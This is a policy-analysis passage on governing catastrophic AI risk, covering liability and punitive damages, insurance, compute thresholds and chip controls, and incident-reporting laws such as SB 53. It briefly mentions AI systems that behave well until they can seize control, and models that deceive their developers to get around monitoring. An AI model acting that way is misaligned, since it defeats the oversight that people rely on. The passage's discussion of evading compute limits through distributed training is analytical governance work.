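For cases with several victims or kinds of injury, Weil gives a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

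*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*S* is the extra award to one claimant, and *N* is the expected harm that no court could compensate. *C*ₚ is the claimant's ordinary compensation, while *C*ₜ is all the compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. *E*ₚ measures how much precautions against the claimant's injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure across all the compensable injuries. A deceived patient would therefore receive a larger share than someone harmed by a fault with little connection to any catastrophe.

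If the accident in the worked example does $50 million of damage, *C*ₜ is 1% of that, or $500,000, and the formula gives an award of $10 billion. But Weil also suggests that courts could estimate *C*ₜ from the harm a system has actually done. *C*ₜ would then be $50 million and the award only $100 million. When it released the system, the developer would have expected to pay $1 million, a hundredth of the intended amount. A law based on the proposal would have to require the first calculation, even though it produces awards that a jury may find absurd.

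### Would it work?

The proposal depends on smaller, related accidents happening before a catastrophe. In the comments on his summary, Weil concedes that it would not work very well if developers expect such accidents to be rare. If an AI system behaved well until it was able to seize control, there would be no earlier accident for courts to punish.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a cheap filter cuts the chance of the small accident from 1% to 0.1% but does nothing about the catastrophe. If extra damages were fixed at $10 billion, the developer would save $90 million in expected payments. Weil's formula is designed to prevent this by raising the award to $100 billion, which keeps the expected payment at $100 million. But few companies could pay that much, so the judgment-proof problem would return.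 And if the filter prevented the small accidents completely, no one would have grounds to sue.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, thinks such punitive damages might violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and punitive damages of $10 billion on top of $50 million in compensation would be a multiple of 200. American law also generally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and no court has based them on harm that never happened. Weil argues that courts have the power to change these doctrines, because deterrence is one purpose of punitive damages, but he considers legislation more likely. With a statute, developers would at least know the rule before they release a model, whereas courts can only announce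 a rule by deciding a case. However, a statute could not override a constitutional limit.

Trout also expects the awards to be too erratic to guide developers. If one jury put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten million and another put it at one in 100,000, their awards in the worked example would be $1 billion and $100 billion. A company might find it safer to invest in lawyers than in research. Weil would have experts use model evaluations to estimate the chance of each path to disaster, and let juries choose any figure within the range a reasonable developer could have reached. This would help more with dangers that evaluators can test directly than with a one-in-a-million failure, because even under ideal conditions it takes about three million runs without a failure to establish that the chance is that low.

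Liability also leaves out some indirect harm. When a leading company releases a more capable model, its rivals may speed up and take less care. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that courts could not reasonably make the first company pay for what its rivals then do.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay before any accident happened. An insurer that covered the $10 billion award in the worked example would have to charge at least $100 million, and it could refuse to cover a developer whose safety work looked poor. Weil wants the required cover to grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A company could then train or release a model only if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford. This resembles a licence, except that the insurer deciding whether to grant it would lose money if the model caused an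 accident.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, takes the design from nuclear power. For accidents that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, liability would be

- strict, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness;
- exclusive, so that only the developer would be liable, and not also the businesses that use its model;
- capped, with compulsory insurance.

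A liability cap set well above what a company owns, and backed by insurance, would increase what victims could collect, because a bankrupt company can't pay out more than its assets. Without a cap, insurers would charge prohibitive premiums. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would mostly lead companies to build less, and would not make them more careful.

The companies most willing to build the most advanced models are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. Insurance may also correct this bias, because premiums are based on the insurer's estimate of the risk rather than the company's. In the nuclear industry, insurers send specialised engineers to inspect plants. Members of the utilities' own mutual insurer must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that carries out inspections. When one utility ignored warnings,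 the institute passed them to the company's board and the nuclear regulator, which led to the chief executive's dismissal.

The nuclear precedent is also harder to interpret because American plants need licences as well as insurance, so their safety record does not show what insurance would achieve on its own. Insurers also had a limited number of plants to inspect, whereas anyone can download a copy of some AI models. Exclusive liability suits AI particularly poorly because a business that removed a model's safeguards could escape liability.

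Private insurers also have limited funds, and their losses stop when they go bankrupt. For uninsurable risks, Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each training run, based on its expected harm. In the worked example, a developer would pay about $100 million before training, whether or not any warning accident followed. The government would estimate the damage from various disasters and survey experts, including the developers, about how likely each one is. A payment rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy for people who expect most others to be honest.

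This would handle the lack of warning shots better than punitive damages would. But the rule rewards honest opinions whether or not they are accurate, and no one can check an estimate of a catastrophe that has never happened. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing, and that a government could not compensate anyone after human extinction, so the fee for that risk would be a tax.

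Insurers have been pulling back from covering AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion leaves more of the risk with the company that buys the policy. This may make a rich developer more careful, but not a company that could not pay the damages anyway.

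### What legislators have done

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A separate EU directive on defective products, revised in 2024, explicitly covers software. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This will help people who suffer personal injuries, but the directive does not address cases where a company cannot pay the damages it owes.

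US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products, which would settle whether ChatGPT is one, and allow people to sue developers in federal court over unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. The bill does not adopt Weil's proposal for punitive damages. A Rhode Island bill from the same year would have made developers liable when their AI system injured someone other than its user, if a human who did the same thing would have been liable, even if the developer had taken considerable care.

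Experts have not been optimistic about American legislation. RAND researchers questioned 24 US-based experts in three rounds in January and February 2025 for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026). The experts rated most of 11 categories of legal and policy measures as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and became more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising measures, and mandatory audits among the least promising.

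That last result is a useful correction to the survey by Uuk and colleagues, whose respondents had to assume that measures would be legally required and well executed. But 24 people is a small sample, and they answered before juries began to hold technology companies liable for the design of their products.

### What the chatbot lawsuits show so far

The best-known early case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense bond with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her suit against Character.AI and Google. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court then dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). There was therefore no verdict on whether the chatbot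 was defective or had caused the boy's death.

Many more suits have followed. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The motion that led to the order listed eight of them, five of which involve deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Eight states have also sued over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to a Reuters report cited in Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

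Courts can sometimes act before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked for several weeks, after his former girlfriend said he would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). Unlike her, the future victims of a pandemic could not identify the person to fear.

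Cases against social media companies offer a better guide to what a jury might do. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user through the design of their platforms. The judge upheld the verdict in June and distinguished the design from the content users had posted, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Lawyers suing AI companies are likely to make the same distinction. However, SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the user won on negligence, and that the court was unwilling to extend product liability to the platforms.

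A New Mexico judge added more than $500 million to a jury's $375 million award against Meta and ordered changes to its products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026). The total is large by ordinary standards, but even if all of it survives Meta's appeal, it will be less than a tenth of the $10 billion in the worked example.

Suits over individual injuries give companies a reason to fix the faults that caused those injuries, such as a chatbot that agrees with a suicidal user. These suits reduce the risk of catastrophe only if the same fixes also make a model less likely to deceive its developers or help a terrorist, and nobody has measured whether they do. A large developer can also afford the awards in these suits, so they are weak evidence of how a company behaves when the possible damage far exceeds its assets.

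The Florida State University cases are the closest to a catastrophic misuse case, because the victims were strangers whom a user deliberately attacked. If the courts decide that OpenAI owed them no duty, victims of a chatbot-assisted biological attack would probably face the same obstacle. A ruling for the families would make such claims easier to bring, but each victim would still have to prove causation. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI was again asking the court to dismiss the claims, according to Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026).

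## What could governments control by controlling chips and data centres?

By controlling chips and data centres, governments could find most of the very large training runs and prevent some developers from carrying them out. They would have much more trouble with training spread over many small sites, and they would learn little about how people use a finished model. An advantage of compute governance over licences and lawsuits is that it can begin without a judgement about whether a model is dangerous, since officials can count chips before a developer has trained anything.

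### Why chips are easier to control than code

Girish Sastry and colleagues made the standard case for governing compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to Ansari's summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they argue that compute has three useful properties that data, algorithms and trained models lack. It is detectable because large training runs need buildings that draw a lot of power. It is excludable because a seller can refuse to supply a chip, whereas anyone who has a file can copy it. It is quantifiable because the number of operations roughly indicates what a model can do.

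Very few companies make the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

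A government that controls the supply chain for AI chips and data centres can see who is training large models, steer chips towards some users and away from others, and stop developers that break the rules. Belfield proposes combining all three by letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept safety regulation. Some parts of a comprehensive scheme already exist.

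| Part | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting thresholds | Developers that use more than a set amount of training compute must report or test their models | In force in the EU and California |
| Export controls | Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips or chipmaking tools to certain countries | In force in the United States, with major restrictions since 2022 |
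| Customer checks | Companies that rent out chips find out who their customers are and who owns them | Partly required by a US rule of November 2026 |
| Chip registry | A public body records who holds each advanced chip, and where | Proposed |
| On-chip mechanisms | Circuits or software on the chip report its location, count its operations or switch it off | Location software exists, while secure counting needs more research |
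| International verification | Inspectors check what other countries declare | Proposed |

### What a training threshold measures

Developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, every parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes another four or so operations, for a total of about six.

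Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was one of the largest openly available models. With about 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is above the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's SB 53. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10²⁶ FLOP, but set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

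Developers learn to do more with the same compute. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses an estimate that the efficiency of the main phase of training improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could match Llama's performance two years later with a ninth of the compute, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. The compute needed would fall below the European threshold after about 15 months. The pace may differ for any particular ability, because some of the most important improvements help large training runs more than small ones.

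Meanwhile, Ansari reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, which would make it 16 times as large after two years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more of the largest new models, while missing models that can do what last year's regulated models could do.

Regulators cannot fix both problems by moving the threshold. Belfield wants it to rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten say it has to fall to keep covering the same dangerous capabilities. Regulators can let it rise if they are worried about unforeseen abilities in the largest new models. But if they are worried about a known ability, such as helping a novice make a virus, they need to lower it every year and will eventually have to regulate universities and small companies.

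A threshold also depends on developers reporting their compute honestly. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical way to check the figures.

### A first filter, and what gets past it

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), her argument is that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more danger. Thresholds also do not account for improvements developers make to a model's performance after training.

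Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this. They use the threshold as a first filter to select which models officials should examine, and rely on safety evaluations to judge whether those models are dangerous. Belfield concedes that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but points out that developers often discover these only after training, whereas they know in advance how much compute they will use.

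Using thresholds only to decide which models must be tested is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since the developer of a large, harmless model loses only the cost of some tests. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because nobody has to test a model below the threshold. Ansari lists four techniques, taken from work by Pistillo and Villalobos, that could keep a capable model below it: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding a trained model, and using more compute when the model generates answers.

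The last technique is to use more computation during inference, when the trained model is run, by having it reason at greater length or make many attempts and keep the best. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in a model that does this. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a threshold on training compute would not count the extra computation at inference.

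Inference on a single task also uses far too little computation to show up in a data centre's electricity use. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10¹¹ for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If a user had the model make 1,000 attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, it would use about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or two millionths of the compute used to train it.

Regulators would therefore need other tools. Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that commercial providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. But Ansari considers none adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model. Controls that the hosting company applies from outside can survive fine-tuning, but they no longer apply if the user downloads the model and runs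 it elsewhere. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

### Training on many small sites

Compute governance also depends on the assumption that frontier training needs a large data centre. In ordinary training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results over links that carry at least 400 gigabits per second. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps, then the sites exchange compressed summaries of the changes and average them. An ordinary internet connection between sites may then be enough.

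Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), simulated a developer that uses these methods to hide from regulators. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the registration limit in the strictest treaty proposal. The sites communicate at 100 megabits per second with a delay of 100 milliseconds, and the developer has about two years. Rahman used the simulation to look for the cheapest hardware that reaches a given amount of compute, after subtracting the losses from spreading the work across sites.

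| Training compute after those losses | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute an efficient developer would need for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Averaging many copies of the model wastes computation because the copies diverge. With 34 sites, the computation is only 37% as useful as it would be in one data centre. The last column also accounts for memory. A small site can hold only a fairly small model, so the developer has to train it on far more data than is ideal.

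The last column does not support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can produce models as capable as those at the current frontier. After spending $3.8 billion on hardware at 4,706 secret sites, the developer would have a model that an efficient competitor could match with about half the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model. Rahman replies that the adjustment is too harsh for modest overtraining, which many developers choose because smaller models are cheaper to run, but the overtraining here is 51-fold.

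In the simulation, strict limits are easier to evade than loose ones. Breaking a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP takes two sites and $1.6 million, which a university department or a criminal group might manage. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need the resources of a state or a very large company, and thousands of sites where someone might notice it.

These figures also extrapolate a long way. The largest published run using these methods, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the European threshold. Rahman estimated the main losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, but the largest scenario has more than 2,000. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good data and that every site reports on time. But Covenant-72B compressed its messages about nine times as much as the simulation originally assumed, with little loss of quality, so the methods may be improving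 faster than forecasters expect.

Monitoring internet traffic would probably not help. The 10²⁵ run needs less than 40 megabits per second at each site, which is below the average American household's upload speed, and encryption would hide the content. Rahman considers chip registries more promising, because a developer that wastes most of its computation has to buy more chips. Regulators could also require any site with a lot of chip memory to register, even if its chips are slow. Otherwise a developer could fill its sites with older chips, which have a lot of memory for their speed.

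### What treaties would limit

Several groups have proposed international agreements based on compute. Four of these proposals appeared in 2025. Aaron Scher of MIRI and colleagues drafted a treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a "pause button" for compute. Andrea Miotti and colleagues wrote *A Narrow Path*, and Anthony Aguirre wrote *Keep the Future Human*. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared eight proposals, four of which name a threshold.

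| Proposal | Monitoring or licence required above | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP, or a cluster of 16 H100s (monitoring) | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not specified | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (licence) | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (licence) | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

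The proposed limits on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. The first two proposals would ban training another Llama 3.1 405B, while the other two would allow it with a licence. People who support "a treaty on compute" may therefore want to ban training models as large as some that already exist, or only models much larger than any in use.

Belfield suggests a more gradual route, in which an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. Countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. The arrangement would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, followed by random audits. Even countries that doubted the danger would have a reason to join, because they would want the chips.

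### What inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They consider the first two feasible with enough political will. Inspectors could tolerate uncertainty about what a declared data centre is computing, because they could always have its power cut. Since so few factories make advanced chips, governments could track production or even halt it.

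Hidden chips are harder to find in small data centres than in large ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, so satellites can usually spot it. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. An automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods, but deliberate concealment would make detection harder.

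An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the licensing limit of 10¹⁷ in *A Narrow Path* corresponds to about 100 chips, which would fit in a shipping container. Even its prohibition threshold, about 10,000 chips, is near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. A hidden facility could also do a large training run without distributing it across several sites. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than ten months.

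Sales records can narrow the search. According to figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, public information is enough to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. A chip's location can remain unknown even when its owner is known, and Epoch's survey of large data centres has located only about 15% of the chips.

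A treaty that limited only chips would leave developers free to improve their algorithms, so the Scher draft treaty also restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions. Some have precedents. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets member countries demand an inspection of any facility at short notice, although none has yet done so.

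But much AI research needs very little hardware. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s. No known technique could find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to be sure of an improvement eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

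Other proposals would let research continue but require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to making AI safe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which moving compute from customers to safety research early on could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is assumed, and the benefit depends on how productive safety research turns out to be and on whether companies actually use the compute for it. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell training from inference, but it is harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and some projects are both.

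### Could the chips do the monitoring?

Chips that reported their own activity would make inspections less intrusive. Ansari rates twenty hardware mechanisms for readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would most need are the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now. Software can also recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy when users cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. Measuring electricity alone can't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation.

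Counting a chip's operations securely is further off. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, and each would stop working once the chip had used up its authorised allowance. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it would inspect everything that enters or leaves the chip. The cheapest option is to adapt the H100's existing counters, but engineers built them for debugging, and an owner could probably tamper with them.

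Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips had them. In the meantime, other countries may build their own chip industries, and millions of existing chips would have no meter. Ansari suggests that the hardware may not have to be tamper-proof if inspectors can see when someone has interfered with it, as they can with the seals used in nuclear inspections.

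Checking a chip's location is easier. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. The test can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is no longer there, but not who is using it or what for.

### American export controls

The United States has the strongest controls on compute, but it designed them mainly to keep advanced technology from China and other rivals. They do nothing to make an American company's training run safer. They matter for catastrophic risk mainly because they have created some of the machinery a safety regime would need and shown how that machinery can fail.

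For several years, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips could apparently rent them in neighbouring countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with a rule on remote access, which it says is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

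The American rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

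Data centres that share a workload count as one, so a customer cannot avoid the limit simply by dividing a training run between sites. Exporters must also obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership, and treat a refusal as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This paperwork enforces the rule at a scale where satellites would be useless. But two unconnected providers may not realise they are serving parts of the same run.

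The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and supported a bill to extend its authority. BIS now claims that such rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023.

Congress may settle part of the question. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes what they would do:

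- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, and would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking tools.

Eastland reports that the first bill's ban on sales would last at least 18 months, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version that would make the ban permanent.

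Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. Three days before the agreement in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can show American officials where its processors are. The industry's objection therefore looks overstated, at least for customers who cooperate. It is unclear whether the software would work against an owner who tried to fool it.

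Controls also depend on officials being willing to use them. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese buyers, out of 3.4 million requested. That is more than a thousand times the number a Chinese company can now rent abroad before the exporter needs a licence. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the model concerned. Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026.

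### Surveillance and concentrated power

How much compute governance intrudes on privacy depends on what it monitors. Counting the chips in a data centre reveals little about individuals. Monitoring inference could mean examining what people ask a chatbot, and Ansari notes that the law on this is less developed than the technology. Restrictions on research would intrude most. Scher lists options including monitoring software on researchers' work devices, sting operations and lie detectors, but warns that some may prove undesirable.

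Better design could reduce the intrusion. Under one proposal that Belfield describes, an auditor would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, not what it was computing, which would protect both privacy and trade secrets. However, the method would work only on chips the auditor already knew about.

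Concentration of power is harder to prevent by design, because the features that make compute easy to govern also make that control easy to abuse. If all advanced chips sat in a few monitored facilities, inspectors could shut them down quickly, but a government could also do this to silence a critic or cripple another country's economy. Belfield's most ambitious proposal is a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training themselves, which he thinks would be safer and more legitimate than leaving it to large companies. Countries outside the alliance might disagree, as might many of the European experts who named the concentration of power in AI companies as a leading danger.

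## What would incident reporting and whistleblower protection add?

A government that counts chips may know that a company has trained a large model, but not that the model later broke into someone else's computer. The developer is often the first to find out, and in many countries it can choose whether to tell anyone. A reporting duty would remove that choice, and whistleblower protection would make it safer for employees to report an incident if the company didn't. In the best-documented case so far, however, a strict deadline would have shortened a three-month delay by less than a month, because the company took almost two months to notice what its AI agent had done.

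### Why these measures are popular

Incident reporting had the most consistent support in the expert surveys, and whistleblower protection was well supported in the one survey that included it. People can support collecting facts about what goes wrong without agreeing on which danger is greatest. A safety researcher may expect reports of models deceiving their developers, an ethics researcher may expect reports of people wrongly refused a benefit, and someone who thinks both fears are exaggerated may hope the reports will show that.

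*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, makes the related argument that if regulators define incidents by the harm done, they don't have to predict every way AI might cause it. Reporting is also a fairly light burden for companies, since most of the work comes only when something has gone wrong. This may partly explain its popularity, since companies give up much less by supporting reporting than by supporting licensing.

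Other measures depend on the facts that incident reports provide. The value of a licence depends on how common dangerous models are, and an insurer cannot set a sensible premium without knowing how often accidents happen. Evaluators can turn a real failure into a test for the next model. But someone has to read and investigate the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be far larger. Handling reports from a few frontier developers should cost much less.

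### How aviation learns from near misses

In American aviation, accidents and serious incidents are reported to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them, publishes its findings and recommends changes. A separate agency, the FAA, regulates airlines, so the investigators can criticise the rules without criticising their own work.

Less serious problems can go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it confidential reports of near misses, such as two planes coming too close on a runway. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns, warns those who can fix a hazard and publishes the lessons for the industry. People who report their own mistakes can get limited immunity from penalties. Confidentiality and immunity give pilots a reason to report a hazard such as a confusing runway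 sign, which might mislead several of them before it causes a collision.

Nothing comparable exists for AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs an AI Incidents Monitor, but it uses a machine-learning model to collect news reports, so it cannot include a near miss that a company kept to itself.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident". According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means any of the following:

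- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

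The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

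New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that the act also treats loss of control and deception the same way. The main difference is how quickly developers must report incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

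| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| **Deadline** | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Maximum penalty for a large developer** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
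| **Employees** | Specific protection for staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | No specific protection; the state's general whistleblower law applies |

These laws share some features with aviation's incident reporting. California exempts the reports from its public records law and also lets members of the public submit them. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this combination of compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

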